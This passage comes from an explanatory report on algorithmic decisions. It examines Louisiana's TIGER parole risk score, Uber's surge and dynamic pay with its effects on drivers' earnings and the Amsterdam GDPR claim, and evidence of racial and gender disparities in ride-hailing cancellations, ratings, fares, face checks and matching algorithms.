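
TIGER can directly reduce only the number of hearings. It cannot explain why the board granted parole half as often to people who did get a hearing, since they all needed a low score once the law was in force. If the board had kept granting parole in 48% of hearings, the 714 hearings would have produced about 343 paroles. By this calculation, fewer hearings account for about 515 of the 673 lost paroles, but the figure falls to about 280 if we count the drop in the approval rate first. The score was also not the only reason for fewer hearings. The disciplinary rule had become stricter, and the pool of candidates was shrinking because a 2017 reform had already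 let many non-violent prisoners out.

The timing also counts against TIGER as the main cause. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) records 71 paroles in all of 2024. If there were six a month from August to December, there were about 41 in the first seven months, which is also about six a month. The corrections department and the board may count paroles slightly differently, and officials may have begun to apply the law before August. But most of the fall seems to have happened before the law made the score a bar to parole, when the new governor was changing the board.

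Cancelled hearings give a more direct measure of the score's effect. The state cancelled at least 70 because of a prisoner's score between 1 August and 13 December 2024, or about 16 a month. At the old approval rate, those hearings would have led to about eight paroles a month, and at the new rate, about four. The true effect could be larger, because this count leaves out people who never got a hearing date. It could be smaller, because some board members had refused to parole anyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it. Either way, the score blocked a substantial number of people, but it was probably not the main reason paroles fell from 32 to six.

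The other rules can still keep people who pass the test in prison, as a case from July 2025 shows. Tyrone Charles had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20, and a charity had promised him housing and work. He had the low score the law required for a hearing, and two of the three panel members voted to release him. The third, a former police chief whose detectives had investigated the robbery, voted no, so Charles stayed in prison.

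### Louisiana since April 2025

Paroles rose from 71 in 2024 to 114 in 2025, still far below the old level. In August 2025 the board held hearings for prisoners the state wanted to release for deportation, and ProPublica reported that neither the low-score rule nor the disciplinary rule applied to them. If the 2025 total includes those cases, ordinary parole recovered less than the figures suggest. The exemption also shows that the state can set the score aside when it has another reason to release people.

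The board attributes the decline partly to a change in who is in prison. People convicted of violent offences made up about 43% of prisoners in 2012 and more than 55% in 2025, so the cases it hears are harder. That is a reasonable explanation for some of the drop in approvals, but the prison population changed over 13 years, while paroles collapsed within months.

Both the board and its critics cite evidence that parole works. About 23% of people released by the board return to custody within five years, compared with nearly twice that share of everyone released. The comparison has the selective labels problem again, because the board chose people it thought would do well, and they would probably have returned less often than others even without parole. The figures suggest that the board chose fairly well, but they can't show how the people who now never come before it would have behaved.

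The new laws are also likely to be expensive. James Austin, a corrections policy expert, expects the prison population to grow from about 28,000 to about 55,800 in six years. By January 2026 it had risen by about 1,700 since Landry took office, too little to confirm a forecast of that size. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reports a prediction by the Crime and Justice Institute, a research organisation, that the state will need about $2 billion of new prisons by 2034. The governor's office has dismissed such warnings. In June 2026 the legislature passed a corrections budget of $816.8 million for the coming year. Little of the rise in the prison population so far can be due to TIGER. The Lens (2026) points to a separate 2024 measure that raised the minimum share of a sentence people must serve from 35% to 85%.

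Many prisoners whose scores bar them from a parole hearing will still leave prison early, because Louisiana law requires their release once they have earned enough time off for good behaviour. The parole board has no say in these releases, but in 2025 it began reviewing these prisoners' risk and needs information to decide what supervision might help them settle outside. This use is much closer to TIGER's original purpose.

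## How ride-hailing sets prices and pay, and what it leaves out

When somebody orders a ride on an app, the computed price and pay offer take effect within seconds, before anyone at the company looks at them, whereas a judge can stop and question a risk score. Uber describes the process in outline, but outsiders have had to work out much of the rest from drivers' records, court papers and remarks to investors.

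### From a request to an offer

A passenger enters a destination and sees a price before ordering. Once they order, the system searches for nearby drivers who are free or about to finish a trip, chooses one and sends an offer. If that driver declines, the system sends the offer to another driver.

Sending the nearest driver to each passenger in turn can make people wait longer overall. Suppose two passengers, Ana and Ben, request rides at almost the same moment. One driver is two minutes from Ana and three from Ben, and another is four minutes from Ana and nine from Ben. If the first driver goes to Ana and the second to Ben, the passengers' waits total eleven minutes. If the drivers swap, the total is seven. Uber has said that it matches requests in small batches to find such swaps. Neither total includes the time the drivers have already spent waiting for work.

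Worker Info Exchange International, a foundation suing Uber on drivers' behalf, says dispatch, the choice of driver, used to depend mainly on location and arrival time but has become much more complex (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). Outsiders don't know what else affects it.

The price once came from a formula that anyone could check. When requests outran free drivers in an area, Uber applied a surge multiplier:

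fare = (base charge + miles × rate per mile + minutes × rate per minute) × multiplier

With invented rates of £2.50 a trip, £1.25 a mile and 15p a minute, a six-mile, 20-minute trip costs £13 normally and £26 at a price multiplier of 2. If the driver keeps 75%, their pay also doubles, from £9.75 to £19.50.

Uber later replaced the running meter with an upfront fare based on the predicted time and distance. It then introduced dynamic pay, under which drivers no longer receive a fixed share of that fare. This change came to London in early 2023, according to Binns and colleagues, and to Ontario on 8 October 2024, according to the Rideshare Drivers Association of Ontario (2024). In Britain, the system's known inputs include the chance that the driver or passenger will cancel.

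It is unclear whether pay depends on who the driver is. In February 2024 Uber's chief executive told investors that the company was targeting different trips to different drivers, partly according to their behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Computer Weekly's *Uber CEO denies pricing algorithm uses ‘behavioural patterns’* reports his denial that such patterns affect pricing. Both statements could be true if a driver's past behaviour affects which trips they see but not the pay for each trip.

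Drivers quoted by Booth (2026), in *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm*, say that Uber offers the same job to different drivers at different rates. Two different offers aren't enough to show this, because one driver may be further from the pickup or may see the job a minute later. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* found that Uber and Lyft also quoted passengers very different prices for the same rides.

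### The Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took 18 people hostage in a café in central Sydney. Police closed streets, offices sent staff home, and Uber's price multiplier rose as more people in the district requested cars. Press reports at the time described fares at four times the normal rate and a minimum charge of A$100. Uber at first defended the prices on Twitter as a way to bring more drivers to the area. After an outcry it made rides out of the district free and promised refunds to people who had already paid, while continuing to pay drivers the higher rate. It later apologised.

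The system correctly detected more requests than cars, but a siege produces the same imbalance as the end of a concert. After a concert, some people respond to a high price by walking or waiting an hour, which does them little harm. In Sydney, a high price could strand people near a gunman if they could not afford the fare, and it drew drivers towards an area that police were trying to empty.

Uber already had a cap for emergencies in the United States. In July 2014 it had agreed with New York's attorney general to keep emergency multipliers below the three highest levels reached on different days in the previous 60. After the siege, Uber said it would work on a consistent policy for other countries. Uber capped the multiplier at 2.8 when a blizzard reached New York in January 2015.

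A price cap can leave too few cars, and it works only after somebody recognises the emergency. In Sydney, the price rose before anyone at Uber stepped in. Uber eventually avoided a shortage of cars there by making rides free and still paying drivers extra. Separating the fare from the driver's pay cost Uber money that day, but it can also let Uber keep more of the fare.

### Who gains from surge pricing

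Most economists who have studied surge pricing defend it for ordinary busy nights. A higher price gives drivers a reason to come, and passengers who can easily wait drop out, so the others get a car quickly. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing* (Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, 2015) compares two nights in New York. After a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden, with surge pricing on, the number of drivers nearby rose to as much as twice its earlier level, and almost everyone who requested a car got one. On New Year's Eve, a fault turned surge pricing off for 26 minutes, and fewer than a quarter of requests ended in a trip. The drop is large enough to take seriously, even though two nights are a small sample and the researchers worked at or with Uber.

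Surge pricing may work mainly by discouraging passengers. In *Peeking Beneath the Hood of Uber*, Chen, Mislove and Wilson (2015) ran 43 simulated copies of the app in San Francisco and Manhattan for four weeks. They found that surge pricing strongly reduced demand but only weakly increased the number of cars.

Cohen, Hahn and colleagues (2016), in *Using Big Data to Estimate Consumer Surplus*, compared passengers who saw slightly different surge multipliers only because Uber rounds them. From these passengers' choices, they estimated that people gained about $1.60 of value beyond the price for every dollar they spent on Uber's standard service. That figure covers the whole service, and only part of it comes from surge pricing. Castillo, in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, used Uber data and found that, compared with a single price at all times, surge pricing made passengers better off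 by about 3.6% of gross revenue and drivers worse off by about 1%.

These estimates are hard to apply to a siege. They measure a benefit by what people would pay for it, so they give less weight to a frightened person with little money than to a calm person with plenty.

### Pay before and after the change

The study by Binns and colleagues gives the most detailed evidence on what happened after Uber separated pay from fares in Britain. It compares the year before the London launch with the year after. The sums below are adjusted for inflation but do not subtract drivers' costs. The last row is a rough calculation from the first two rows.

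| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Pay per hour logged in and available | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to a pickup or on a trip | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Share of logged-in time spent on jobs | 60% | 53% |

Drivers' pay fell by £3.14 for each hour they were available, but by only £1.10 for each hour on a job. If they had still spent 60% of their available time on jobs, their pay would have fallen by about 66p per available hour. The other £2.48, nearly four-fifths of the loss, came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for the next job than carrying passengers.

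The cause of the fall is hard to establish because longer waits could come from the new pricing system, if higher fares put passengers off, or from recruiting more drivers. At a workshop with the researchers, drivers complained of a recent influx, and one put the number at 10,000. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pay from changes in demand, traffic, the workforce or drivers' behaviour.

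The researchers also followed 114 drivers who worked throughout both years. Their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 drivers worse off and 21 better off. The researchers describe this as a larger drop than the one among all drivers, although £1.45 is less than half of £3.14, probably because the two comparisons treat inflation differently. Since the group stayed the same, its average can't have fallen because lower-earning newcomers joined, but newcomers may still have taken work from everyone else.

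Recruitment is another weakness, because the drivers volunteered through Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that campaigns for gig workers and requests their data for them. The sample was also young, with 58% under 40, compared with 32% of London's licensed private-hire drivers. In an earlier study using Uber's own records, 52% of Uber drivers were under 40, so age is probably a smaller problem than the possibility that the volunteers had grievances.

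The researchers take one result as a sign that drivers' accumulated knowledge had lost its value, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. They trained models to predict the pay for a trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance and time of day, and scored them with R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2022 trips scored −54 when predicting pay in 2023. But in their full results, a model trained on 2017 trips scored 0.79 for 2023, and one trained on 2019 trips scored 0.83 for 2024. Uber also changed what its data fields meant in February 2022, so part of the failure may come from the 2022 data. A model trained on 2023 trips predicted 2024 pay well, so drivers could probably learn the new pattern too.

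### A larger cut behind a stable average

The evidence on Uber's cut of fares is more direct, because it compares the passenger's fare with the driver's pay on the same trips. In Britain, Uber used to keep a fixed 20% of the fare, and later 25%. Under dynamic pay, its median cut was 29%. It kept more than half the fare on some trips, and on others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. The mean cut stayed at 25%, as Uber had said, but only 46% of drivers kept an average of at least 75% of their fares.

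Binns and colleagues found that Uber tended to take a larger percentage of higher fares. If a driver made two trips, at £20 and £40, Uber would tend to take more than twice as much money from the second.

| Uber's cut of the £20 fare | Uber's cut of the £40 fare | Driver receives | Uber keeps | Uber's share of the £60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | £45 | £15 | 25% |
| 25% | 45% | £37 | £23 | 38% |
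| 5% | 45% | £41 | £19 | 32% |

The driver earns £8 less in the second row than in the first. In the third row, the two cuts still average 25%, but the driver earns £4 less than with a flat 25%. Uber's average percentage cut across trips can therefore stay the same while Uber keeps more of the money.

When the BBC reported that Uber took up to 47% of some fares, Uber replied that this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that its take rate had been stable for years. A weekly figure based on total fares and total pay would show the shift in this example. Uber now shows drivers a weekly take rate, but it subtracts passengers' discounts and third-party fees from its own share, so the figure can't be compared directly with the study's. Drivers still can't see the split for each trip, and Uber forbids them from asking passengers what they paid.

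The study also estimates that Uber's revenue per hour on a trip, after paying the driver, rose by 38%, from £8.47 between 2020 and early 2022 to £11.70 in 2023 and 2024. It mentions no adjustment for inflation. British retail prices rose by roughly a quarter between the two periods, so if the sums are unadjusted, inflation accounts for most of the increase. Because of the change in Uber's data fields, the study has no usable take rates for the year just before dynamic pay.

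### Chicago without the drivers

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to report every trip, so its public dataset avoids the problem of relying on volunteers. *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns* (Dang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses these reports for 2018 to 2023. Passenger payments per hour of driving rose steeply from early 2021, peaked that August and declined through 2023.

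The city removes anything that identifies a driver, so the researchers simulated drivers by joining trips together. They started with a random trip and looked for another that began within 15 minutes and a mile of its end. They repeated this until no trip qualified or the simulated driver had worked eight hours or 25 trips. In one August week in 2019 and another in 2023, simulated drivers who worked late at night earned more per hour than those who worked by day. Those around the airport and downtown earned more than those in outlying areas. One group on the South Side in 2023 earned as little as $12.74 an hour.

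That figure is what passengers paid in total, including tips and charges, because the data doesn't record driver pay. Uber's average take rate worldwide was 29.3% in the second quarter of 2023. If Uber kept that share of the total, drivers would earn about $9 an hour before costs. The researchers also assumed 15 minutes of waiting time for every trip.

Chicago's data can therefore show where and when passengers' spending is low, but it can't confirm the British findings about Uber's cut or longer waits. The simulation is more useful for comparing areas and hours than for estimating anyone's income. To check dynamic pay, a city would have to require companies to report the driver's pay for each trip and how long each driver waits.

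### The claim in Amsterdam

In September 2026 Worker Info Exchange International announced a collective action against Uber in the Amsterdam District Court. According to the official summary, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the action covers anyone who has driven at least one Uber trip since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The foundation mainly argues that Uber's decisions about pay and dispatch fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law, which restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect a person. It also alleges that Uber had no legal basis for training its algorithms on drivers' data, and that it sent their data to the United States without proper safeguards between August 2021 and November 2023. The foundation wants Uber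 to stop these pay and dispatch practices, destroy the data used for them and compensate drivers.

The foundation commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate the losses. Press coverage led with an average loss of £5,300 a year for affected British drivers. According to the court summary, this average covers only the 66.7% of British drivers in the data whose income fell. If the rest broke even, the average loss across the whole sample would be about £3,560, and it would be lower if any of them gained. In the Dutch data, 48% of drivers lost income, and their average loss was €7,508 a year.

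Oxera's estimates also rely on trip records that the foundation obtained through data requests, so the British figures may share the weaknesses of the Oxford sample and should not count as independent confirmation of the Oxford findings. The two analyses also use different starting dates. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says Uber began fixing prices in advance in 2020 and varying its British commission in 2022. If that is right, the Oxford study's "before" year already included some of the change.

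Uber categorically rejects the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). When Uber introduced dynamic pricing in London in 2023, a spokesperson said it was "categorically false" that the algorithm used personal data or profiling, according to Computer Weekly's *Uber introduces dynamic pricing algorithm in London*. Part of Uber's defence is harder to make because a Dutch appeal court had earlier found that the way Uber assigned rides and calculated prices met the legal test for automated decisions, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*. That finding entitled drivers to information about how those decisions worked. The court did not decide whether the decisions had reduced anyone's pay.

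The new case is at an early stage. The foundation sent Uber a formal warning letter in November 2025, according to *Invitation : Online workshop* (2025), a notice from the European trade union confederation ETUC. The next steps in a Dutch collective action are a writ and then a decision on whether the claim is admissible and who may represent the group, according to *Unlocking the WAMCA*, a guide from the law firm De Brauw. Chambers and Partners' *Collective Redress and Class Actions* (2025) reports a further legal obstacle: a Dutch court had asked the EU's Court of Justice whether an organisation can claim GDPR damages for people who have not expressly authorised it.

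Uber is also fighting a fine of nearly €825 million, which the Dutch data protection authority imposed in August 2026 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The fine concerns the automated deactivation of drivers' accounts (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It shows that regulators will apply the rules on automated decisions to Uber, but it is not evidence about pay.

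### Error or objective

Some low pay could result from error. If Uber's model underestimates how long roadworks will delay a trip, the driver's upfront pay will be too low, and better traffic data would help. But random errors would also overpay drivers on other trips, and they don't easily explain why Uber keeps a larger percentage of expensive fares.

Drivers can spend time waiting for trips even when the system makes no errors. In a hypothetical city, passengers take 240 trips in an hour. Each trip occupies a driver for 20 minutes, including the journey to the pickup, and Uber pays the driver £12 per trip.

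| | 100 drivers logged in | 160 drivers logged in |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on jobs | 80 | 80 |
| Hours spent waiting | 20 | 80 |
| Uber's total payment to drivers | £2,880 | £2,880 |
| Pay per hour on a job | £36 | £36 |
| Pay per hour logged in | £28.80 | £18 |

With 160 drivers, passengers get cars sooner and Uber pays no more. Uber's spokesperson said in 2023 that upfront pricing was designed to make the service more reliable for riders, which would create more trips for drivers. A large pool of idle drivers makes the service more reliable, even if nobody at Uber wants drivers to earn less. The claimants allege that Uber trained its system to maximise profit at drivers' expense. The pattern of take rates fits that allegation, but it would also fit a system that uses money from expensive trips to subsidise cheap ones that drivers would otherwise refuse. Distinguishing the two would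 require Uber's records of what the system optimises.

Drivers choose when to log in, and many value that freedom, but it limits what higher rates can achieve. In a study of Uber's fare changes in American cities, Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found that higher fares raised drivers' hourly earnings at first. The gain disappeared within about two months, as drivers worked longer hours and spent more of them waiting. If British drivers respond in the same way, raising the £12 payment would mostly increase the time they spend waiting for work.

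If Uber paid drivers £10 an hour for waiting time, this would cost it £200 in the invented city with 100 drivers and £800 with 160. Uber would then have a reason to limit how many people log in at once, and some drivers would lose the freedom to work whenever they like.

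## How ride-hailing can discriminate without using race or sex

In that invented city, every driver earns the same £12 for a trip. A uniform rule like this can still leave one group worse off, because ride-hailing also depends on drivers' and passengers' choices, on where people live, and on software that checks drivers' faces. American law calls such an unequal effect disparate impact, and distinguishes it from disparate treatment, which means intentionally treating a group worse.

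### Drivers who cancel

Ge, Knittel and colleagues (2020), in *Racial discrimination in transportation network companies*, sent passengers on nearly 1,000 Uber and Lyft rides in Boston. The passengers switched at random between accounts with African American-sounding and white-sounding names. Uber drivers saw the name only after accepting a trip, and they were twice as likely to cancel if it sounded African American. Lyft drivers saw the name before accepting, and it made no difference to their cancellations. They may still have discriminated, because they could decline a request after seeing the name.

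Refusals at that earlier stage can be common. In *Disabled and Romani passengers face similar levels of discrimination*, Simonovits, Kurdi and Simonovits (2023) sent 1,005 requests on a Hungarian carpooling platform where drivers approve each passenger. Drivers approved 70% of requests from a comparison group, 56% from disabled passengers and 52% from Roma passengers.

American platforms responded to evidence of bias by removing riders' names and photos from the request. In *When Transparency Fails*, Mejia and Parker tested what drivers did once those details appeared. In autumn 2018 they made 3,200 requests in Washington, D.C., all from one Metro station to one airport, and waited three minutes each time to see whether the driver cancelled. Bias at the request stage had gone, because drivers could not see who was asking. After accepting, however, they were 2.5 to 3 times as likely to cancel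 on a Black rider as on a white one, according to American University's *Ride Fair?*

Mejia and Parker, in *Online Appendix for “When Transparency Fails*, give full counts for a smaller version they ran in 2017.

| | Requests | Cancelled by driver | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White rider, off-peak | 395 | 13 | 3.3% |
| Black rider, off-peak | 388 | 32 | 8.2% |
| White rider, peak | 393 | 12 | 3.1% |
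| Black rider, peak | 391 | 18 | 4.6% |

Chance could easily produce the racial gap at peak times, 18 cancellations against 12, although the appendix lists it as highly significant. The off-peak gap is much less likely to be due to chance. The larger experiment also found that drivers cancelled on Black riders less often at peak times, perhaps because they did not want to give up better-paid trips. Both experiments used a single route and four faces, so the exact ratios may not hold elsewhere.

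These cancellations add little to the average wait. Ge and colleagues found no measurable increase in waits on Uber, although their 2016 working paper had reported waits up to 35% longer for Black passengers in Seattle. Suppose cancellations rise from 5% of requests to 10%, and each one delays the passenger by four minutes. The average wait then rises by only 12 seconds, which would be hard to detect in an experiment with 1,000 rides. In *Ride-hailing technology mitigates effects of driver racial discrimination* (2024), Cobb, Mohan and colleagues simulated Chicago's trips and found that quick rematching nearly eliminated the effect of biased drivers on average waits. Even when the average barely changes, a passenger can still face a long wait if three drivers cancel in a row.

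Brown (2019) found in *The Equalizer* that the racial gap in service was much larger for taxis than for Uber and Lyft. In late 2017, 18 students ordered more than 1,700 Uber, Lyft and taxi rides from two central places in Los Angeles. Black riders waited 52 seconds longer than white riders for an Uber, 64 seconds longer for a Lyft, and ten and a half minutes longer for a taxi. More than a quarter of Black riders' taxi trips fell through, compared with about 15% of white riders' trips. On Uber and Lyft the gap in cancellations was four percentage points, and only four of 1,271 requests ended without a ride. The riders were aged 20 to 30, had high ratings and travelled between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m., so the study can't show how the apps treat older people or people travelling late at night. But it is good evidence that ride-hailing has reduced an old racial gap, though not eliminated it.

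An app could hide the rider's identity until the driver arrives. Parker doubts this would help, because drivers might then drive past Black passengers on the street, as taxi drivers used to.

Knittel, MacKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Using Information to Curb Racial Discrimination*, tested two changes to Uber's driver app. The trial covered 10,800 drivers in Boston, Los Angeles and Seattle in autumn 2018. A third of them saw the passenger's rating in larger, recoloured type, a third saw the passenger's name before accepting, and the rest used the ordinary screen. Drivers using the ordinary screen cancelled more often on passengers whose names were more common among African Americans. The larger, recoloured rating eliminated this pattern, while showing the name early had little effect.

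If that result holds, the repair is remarkably simple. The result also suggests that some drivers had been using race to guess how a passenger would behave. However, the registry entry by Knittel (2024) shows that the team did not randomise names and that two of the investigators worked for Uber. The team registered the trial six years after it ended, so readers can't tell from the entry which comparisons were planned in advance. The passenger's rating also comes from earlier drivers, who may have marked Black passengers down.

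Brown suggests that companies track discriminatory cancellations and penalise the drivers responsible. How well this would work depends on how many drivers discriminate. Cobb and colleagues estimated that at least 3% of drivers must discriminate to produce the known gaps, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Ride-Hailing Apps Mitigate Impact of Racial Discrimination*. If a few drivers cause most of the gap, each must cancel on Black riders very often, and Uber could find them in its records. If many drivers each cancel slightly more often, no driver's record will look unusual.

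### Passengers who rate

Prejudiced passengers can also affect drivers' jobs through the ratings they give. *Discriminating Tastes* (Rosenblat, Barocas and colleagues, 2016) describes how Uber's ratings worked at the time. Passengers gave one to five stars, and a driver's score was usually the average of the last 500 rated trips. A driver whose average fell below a local target of around 4.6 risked "deactivation", Uber's word for suspension or dismissal. Many passengers did not know this and thought four stars was a good mark.

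Even a little prejudice matters under such a rule. In the invented example below, two drivers give identical service, but 50 of driver B's 500 passengers give four stars when they would have given a white driver five.

| | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Five stars | 410 | 360 |
| Four stars | 50 | 100 |
| Three stars | 20 | 20 |
| One star | 20 | 20 |
| Average | 4.66 | 4.56 |

Driver B falls below the target, although nobody at Uber has considered race and perhaps none of the 50 passengers meant to get anyone dismissed. Some drivers received warnings based on only their last 25 or 50 trips, where a handful of low ratings would be enough to put a driver below the target.

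Rosenblat and colleagues had no ratings broken down by race, so they could not show that this happened at Uber. They judged it likely based on other research, including experiments in which online buyers offered less for an iPod held in a Black hand. Evidence from other workplaces has since become stronger. Brookings' *How customer feedback surveys perpetuate workplace inequality* describes signs of racial and gender bias in customers' ratings at an American restaurant chain.

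American employment law offers drivers little help. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that the main federal statute protects employees, while Uber classifies its drivers as contractors. Even if a court treated them as employees, Uber could argue that ratings are job-related and that it has no other practical way to supervise so many people. A driver would also need data that only Uber has.

The most promising repair is to change the rating scale. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* describes an online platform that replaced its five-star scale with thumbs up or down without warning. Afterwards, racial gaps in workers' ratings and income were no longer visible. Other things may have changed too, but online experiments supported the explanation that a choice between two options makes customers decide whether the work was good. According to Murray, writing for Rice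 University's business school, the platform loses little information because 85% of customers already give five stars.

In the example, if everyone who gave four or five stars gave a thumbs up instead, both drivers would score 92%. But a passenger prejudiced enough to give one star would still give a thumbs down. To catch those cases, Uber could check complaints about speeding against data from the driver's phone. This would mean watching drivers more closely, and no sensor can check a complaint about rudeness. Uber could also raise the average ratings of groups that suffer from bias, but it would need to know each driver's race and the size of the bias.

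Rosenblat and colleagues add that a prejudiced rating is not strictly an error if ratings are meant to record how satisfied customers feel. If Uber wants to know who drives well, customer satisfaction is a poor target. A better rating scale can make that target less harmful, but only Uber can decide whether drivers should lose work because passengers are dissatisfied.

### One pay formula for men and women

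A pay formula can produce a pay gap even if everybody behaves fairly. In *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* (2021), Cook, Diamond and colleagues examined records of more than 1.8 million American Uber drivers from 2015 to 2017. Uber paid men and women by the same time-and-distance formula, and its dispatch system did not consider sex, but men still earned about 7% more per hour.

Cook and colleagues attributed the whole gap in hourly earnings between men and women to three differences. Roughly half came from speed, because men drove slightly faster and so completed more paid distance in an hour. About a third came from experience, which teaches drivers where to wait and which trips to refuse. Women had less of it on average because they worked fewer hours and left the platform sooner. The rest came from where people drove, which depended largely on where they lived and to a lesser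 extent on safety.

Faster drivers earn more because the formula pays by the mile. Suppose it pays $1 a mile and 20 cents a minute. In an hour of continuous trips, someone averaging 20 miles an hour earns $32, and someone averaging 22 earns $34, or about 6% more. If Uber instead pays a fixed sum for each trip, as it often does under dynamic pay, the faster driver completes 10% more trips and earns 10% more. Dynamic pay could therefore reward speed more than the old formula did, but Cook and colleagues' data ends too early to test this.

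Explaining the pay gap does not settle whether it is fair. Many people would accept higher pay for skill. Higher pay for speed is harder to defend if faster driving causes more crashes. And a woman who avoids a profitable area at night because she fears assault has not chosen lower pay in the ordinary sense.

Uber's pay formula never used sex, so there is no biased variable to remove. Uber could change the formula to pay only for time, which would remove the reward for speed but encourage drivers to dawdle. It could also show new drivers which areas and hours pay best, so they rely less on months of trial and error. Neither change would make a dangerous area safer or give drivers with children more hours to learn the job.

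### Fares and waits by neighbourhood

Pandey and Caliskan (2021), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy's Price Discrimination Algorithms*, combined about 100 million Chicago trips with census data on the neighbourhoods where they began or ended. Fares per mile were higher in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents (0.32), more poverty (0.28), younger residents (0.69) and more education (0.24). The figures in parentheses are differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely fares vary. The differences for non-white residents and poverty are fairly small by the usual conventions, and the link with education does not fit the simple explanation that the algorithm overcharges disadvantaged areas.

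Dang and colleagues note that the data leaves out details about passengers and drivers, so it cannot show that Uber or Lyft charged a Black passenger more than a white one for the same trip. The passenger on a trip from a mostly Black neighbourhood may be a white visitor. Brown makes the same point about nightlife districts in poor areas, where ride-hailing could serve visitors but hardly any residents.

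Trip length can also create a gap in fares per mile. Suppose everyone in a city pays $3 plus $1 a mile. A two-mile trip costs $5, or $2.50 a mile, while a six-mile trip costs $9, or $1.50 a mile. A neighbourhood whose residents mostly take short trips will look expensive even though everyone faces the same prices. A shortage of drivers could also raise fares there. To test whether individuals are treated unequally, researchers would need to send matched passengers on the same trip at the same moment, as Ge and colleagues did for cancellations.

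Unequal effects on neighbourhoods can matter even when no individual faces discrimination. In Cobb and colleagues' simulation, Black riders in Chicago waited notably longer even when every driver treated all riders equally. Many of them live on the South Side, far from the busy downtown streets where drivers gather. Chicago's housing patterns reflect a long history of discrimination.

Brown's results from Los Angeles are more encouraging. She analysed 6.3 million Lyft trips from autumn 2016 and, after accounting for features such as density, found no sign that Lyft served poor or mostly non-white neighbourhoods less. People in low-income and majority-Black areas took more trips each, and use was highest where few households owned cars. But residents of majority-Asian and majority-Hispanic neighbourhoods took fewer trips, possibly because some lacked smartphones or bank accounts.

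A company could remove location from its pricing model or cap fares in particular areas, though this would probably lengthen waits where drivers are scarce. Paying drivers extra to serve those areas could reduce both fares and waits, but someone would have to pay for it, and it would not change where people live.

### Face checks and the case of Pa Edrissa Manjang

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black courier for Uber Eats in England, lost access to his account in 2021 after the app repeatedly asked him for selfies to prove his identity. Uber told him the pictures did not match. He brought a claim for race discrimination with support from his union and Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission. Uber settled in March 2024, before the full hearing, so no tribunal decided whether the software worked less well on his face. Uber said people review the results and that automated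 checks were not the reason he lost access.

Face recognition can falsely accept an impostor or falsely reject the right person, and only a false rejection locks out an honest courier. A 2019 study by NIST, the American standards institute, found that false acceptance rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of ten or more, while false rejection rates usually differed by less than a factor of three. The best algorithms in NIST's more recent tests falsely reject well under 1% of people when the photographs are good.

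Complete products do worse, because people take selfies in poor light on cheap phones. In a 2024 study for the US General Services Administration, researchers tested five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document, and only two performed equally well across demographic groups. Checking a courier's new selfie against an old one is an easier task, so these results are a reason for concern about such systems but can't be used to estimate Uber's error rate.

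When checks are frequent, even a low error rate can produce repeated wrong rejections. If the software wrongly rejects one selfie in 500, a courier who takes three a day on 250 days a year can expect 1.5 wrong rejections annually. If the rate is three times as high for darker-skinned couriers, they can expect 4.5. Better training images and cameras could reduce both numbers. The harm from each mistake depends on how Uber responds. If a trained person checked the rejection within minutes, the courier would face a short delay instead of losing their livelihood.

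### Building fairness into matching

Some researchers want the algorithm that matches passengers with drivers to take fairness into account. Kumar, Shah and colleagues (2025) built *FairVizARD*, a tool for comparing two matching algorithms side by side. It maps a day of Manhattan taxi requests, simulates 1,000 drivers, and shows which requests go unmet, how long passengers wait and how evenly trips are spread among drivers. Users decide what is fair, and Kumar and colleagues asked 18 people to rank algorithms for fairness to passengers, drivers and the company.

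They also propose a measure called zonal fairness. For each pair of zones, it divides the number of requests the algorithm matched by the number it received, then takes the lowest result:

zonal fairness = lowest value of (matched requests ÷ all requests), over every pair of zones

If the algorithm matches 90 of 100 requests from downtown to the station but only 3 of 10 from downtown to an outlying estate, zonal fairness is 0.3, the match rate for the worst-served journey. A citywide average would hide that low rate. But the measure is fragile, because it falls to zero if the only request between two quiet zones goes unmatched.

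In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) train a matching algorithm to balance short waits, fair waits and drivers' preferences. In simulations with New York data, it improved efficiency by about 2%, fairness by about 5% and the match with drivers' preferences by about 10% compared with existing methods. These gains depend on how Jiang and colleagues define fairness and preference.

People in the same area at the same hour should wait equally long. Between areas, the target wait is proportional to

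C = β × passengers ÷ drivers who prefer to work there

where β is an adjustable setting. Suppose two areas have 100 passengers each, but 50 drivers prefer one and only ten prefer the other. With the same β, C is 2 in the first area and 10 in the second. If the target wait is three minutes in the first, it is 15 in the second. The longer wait that Cobb and colleagues found on Chicago's South Side could therefore count as fair.

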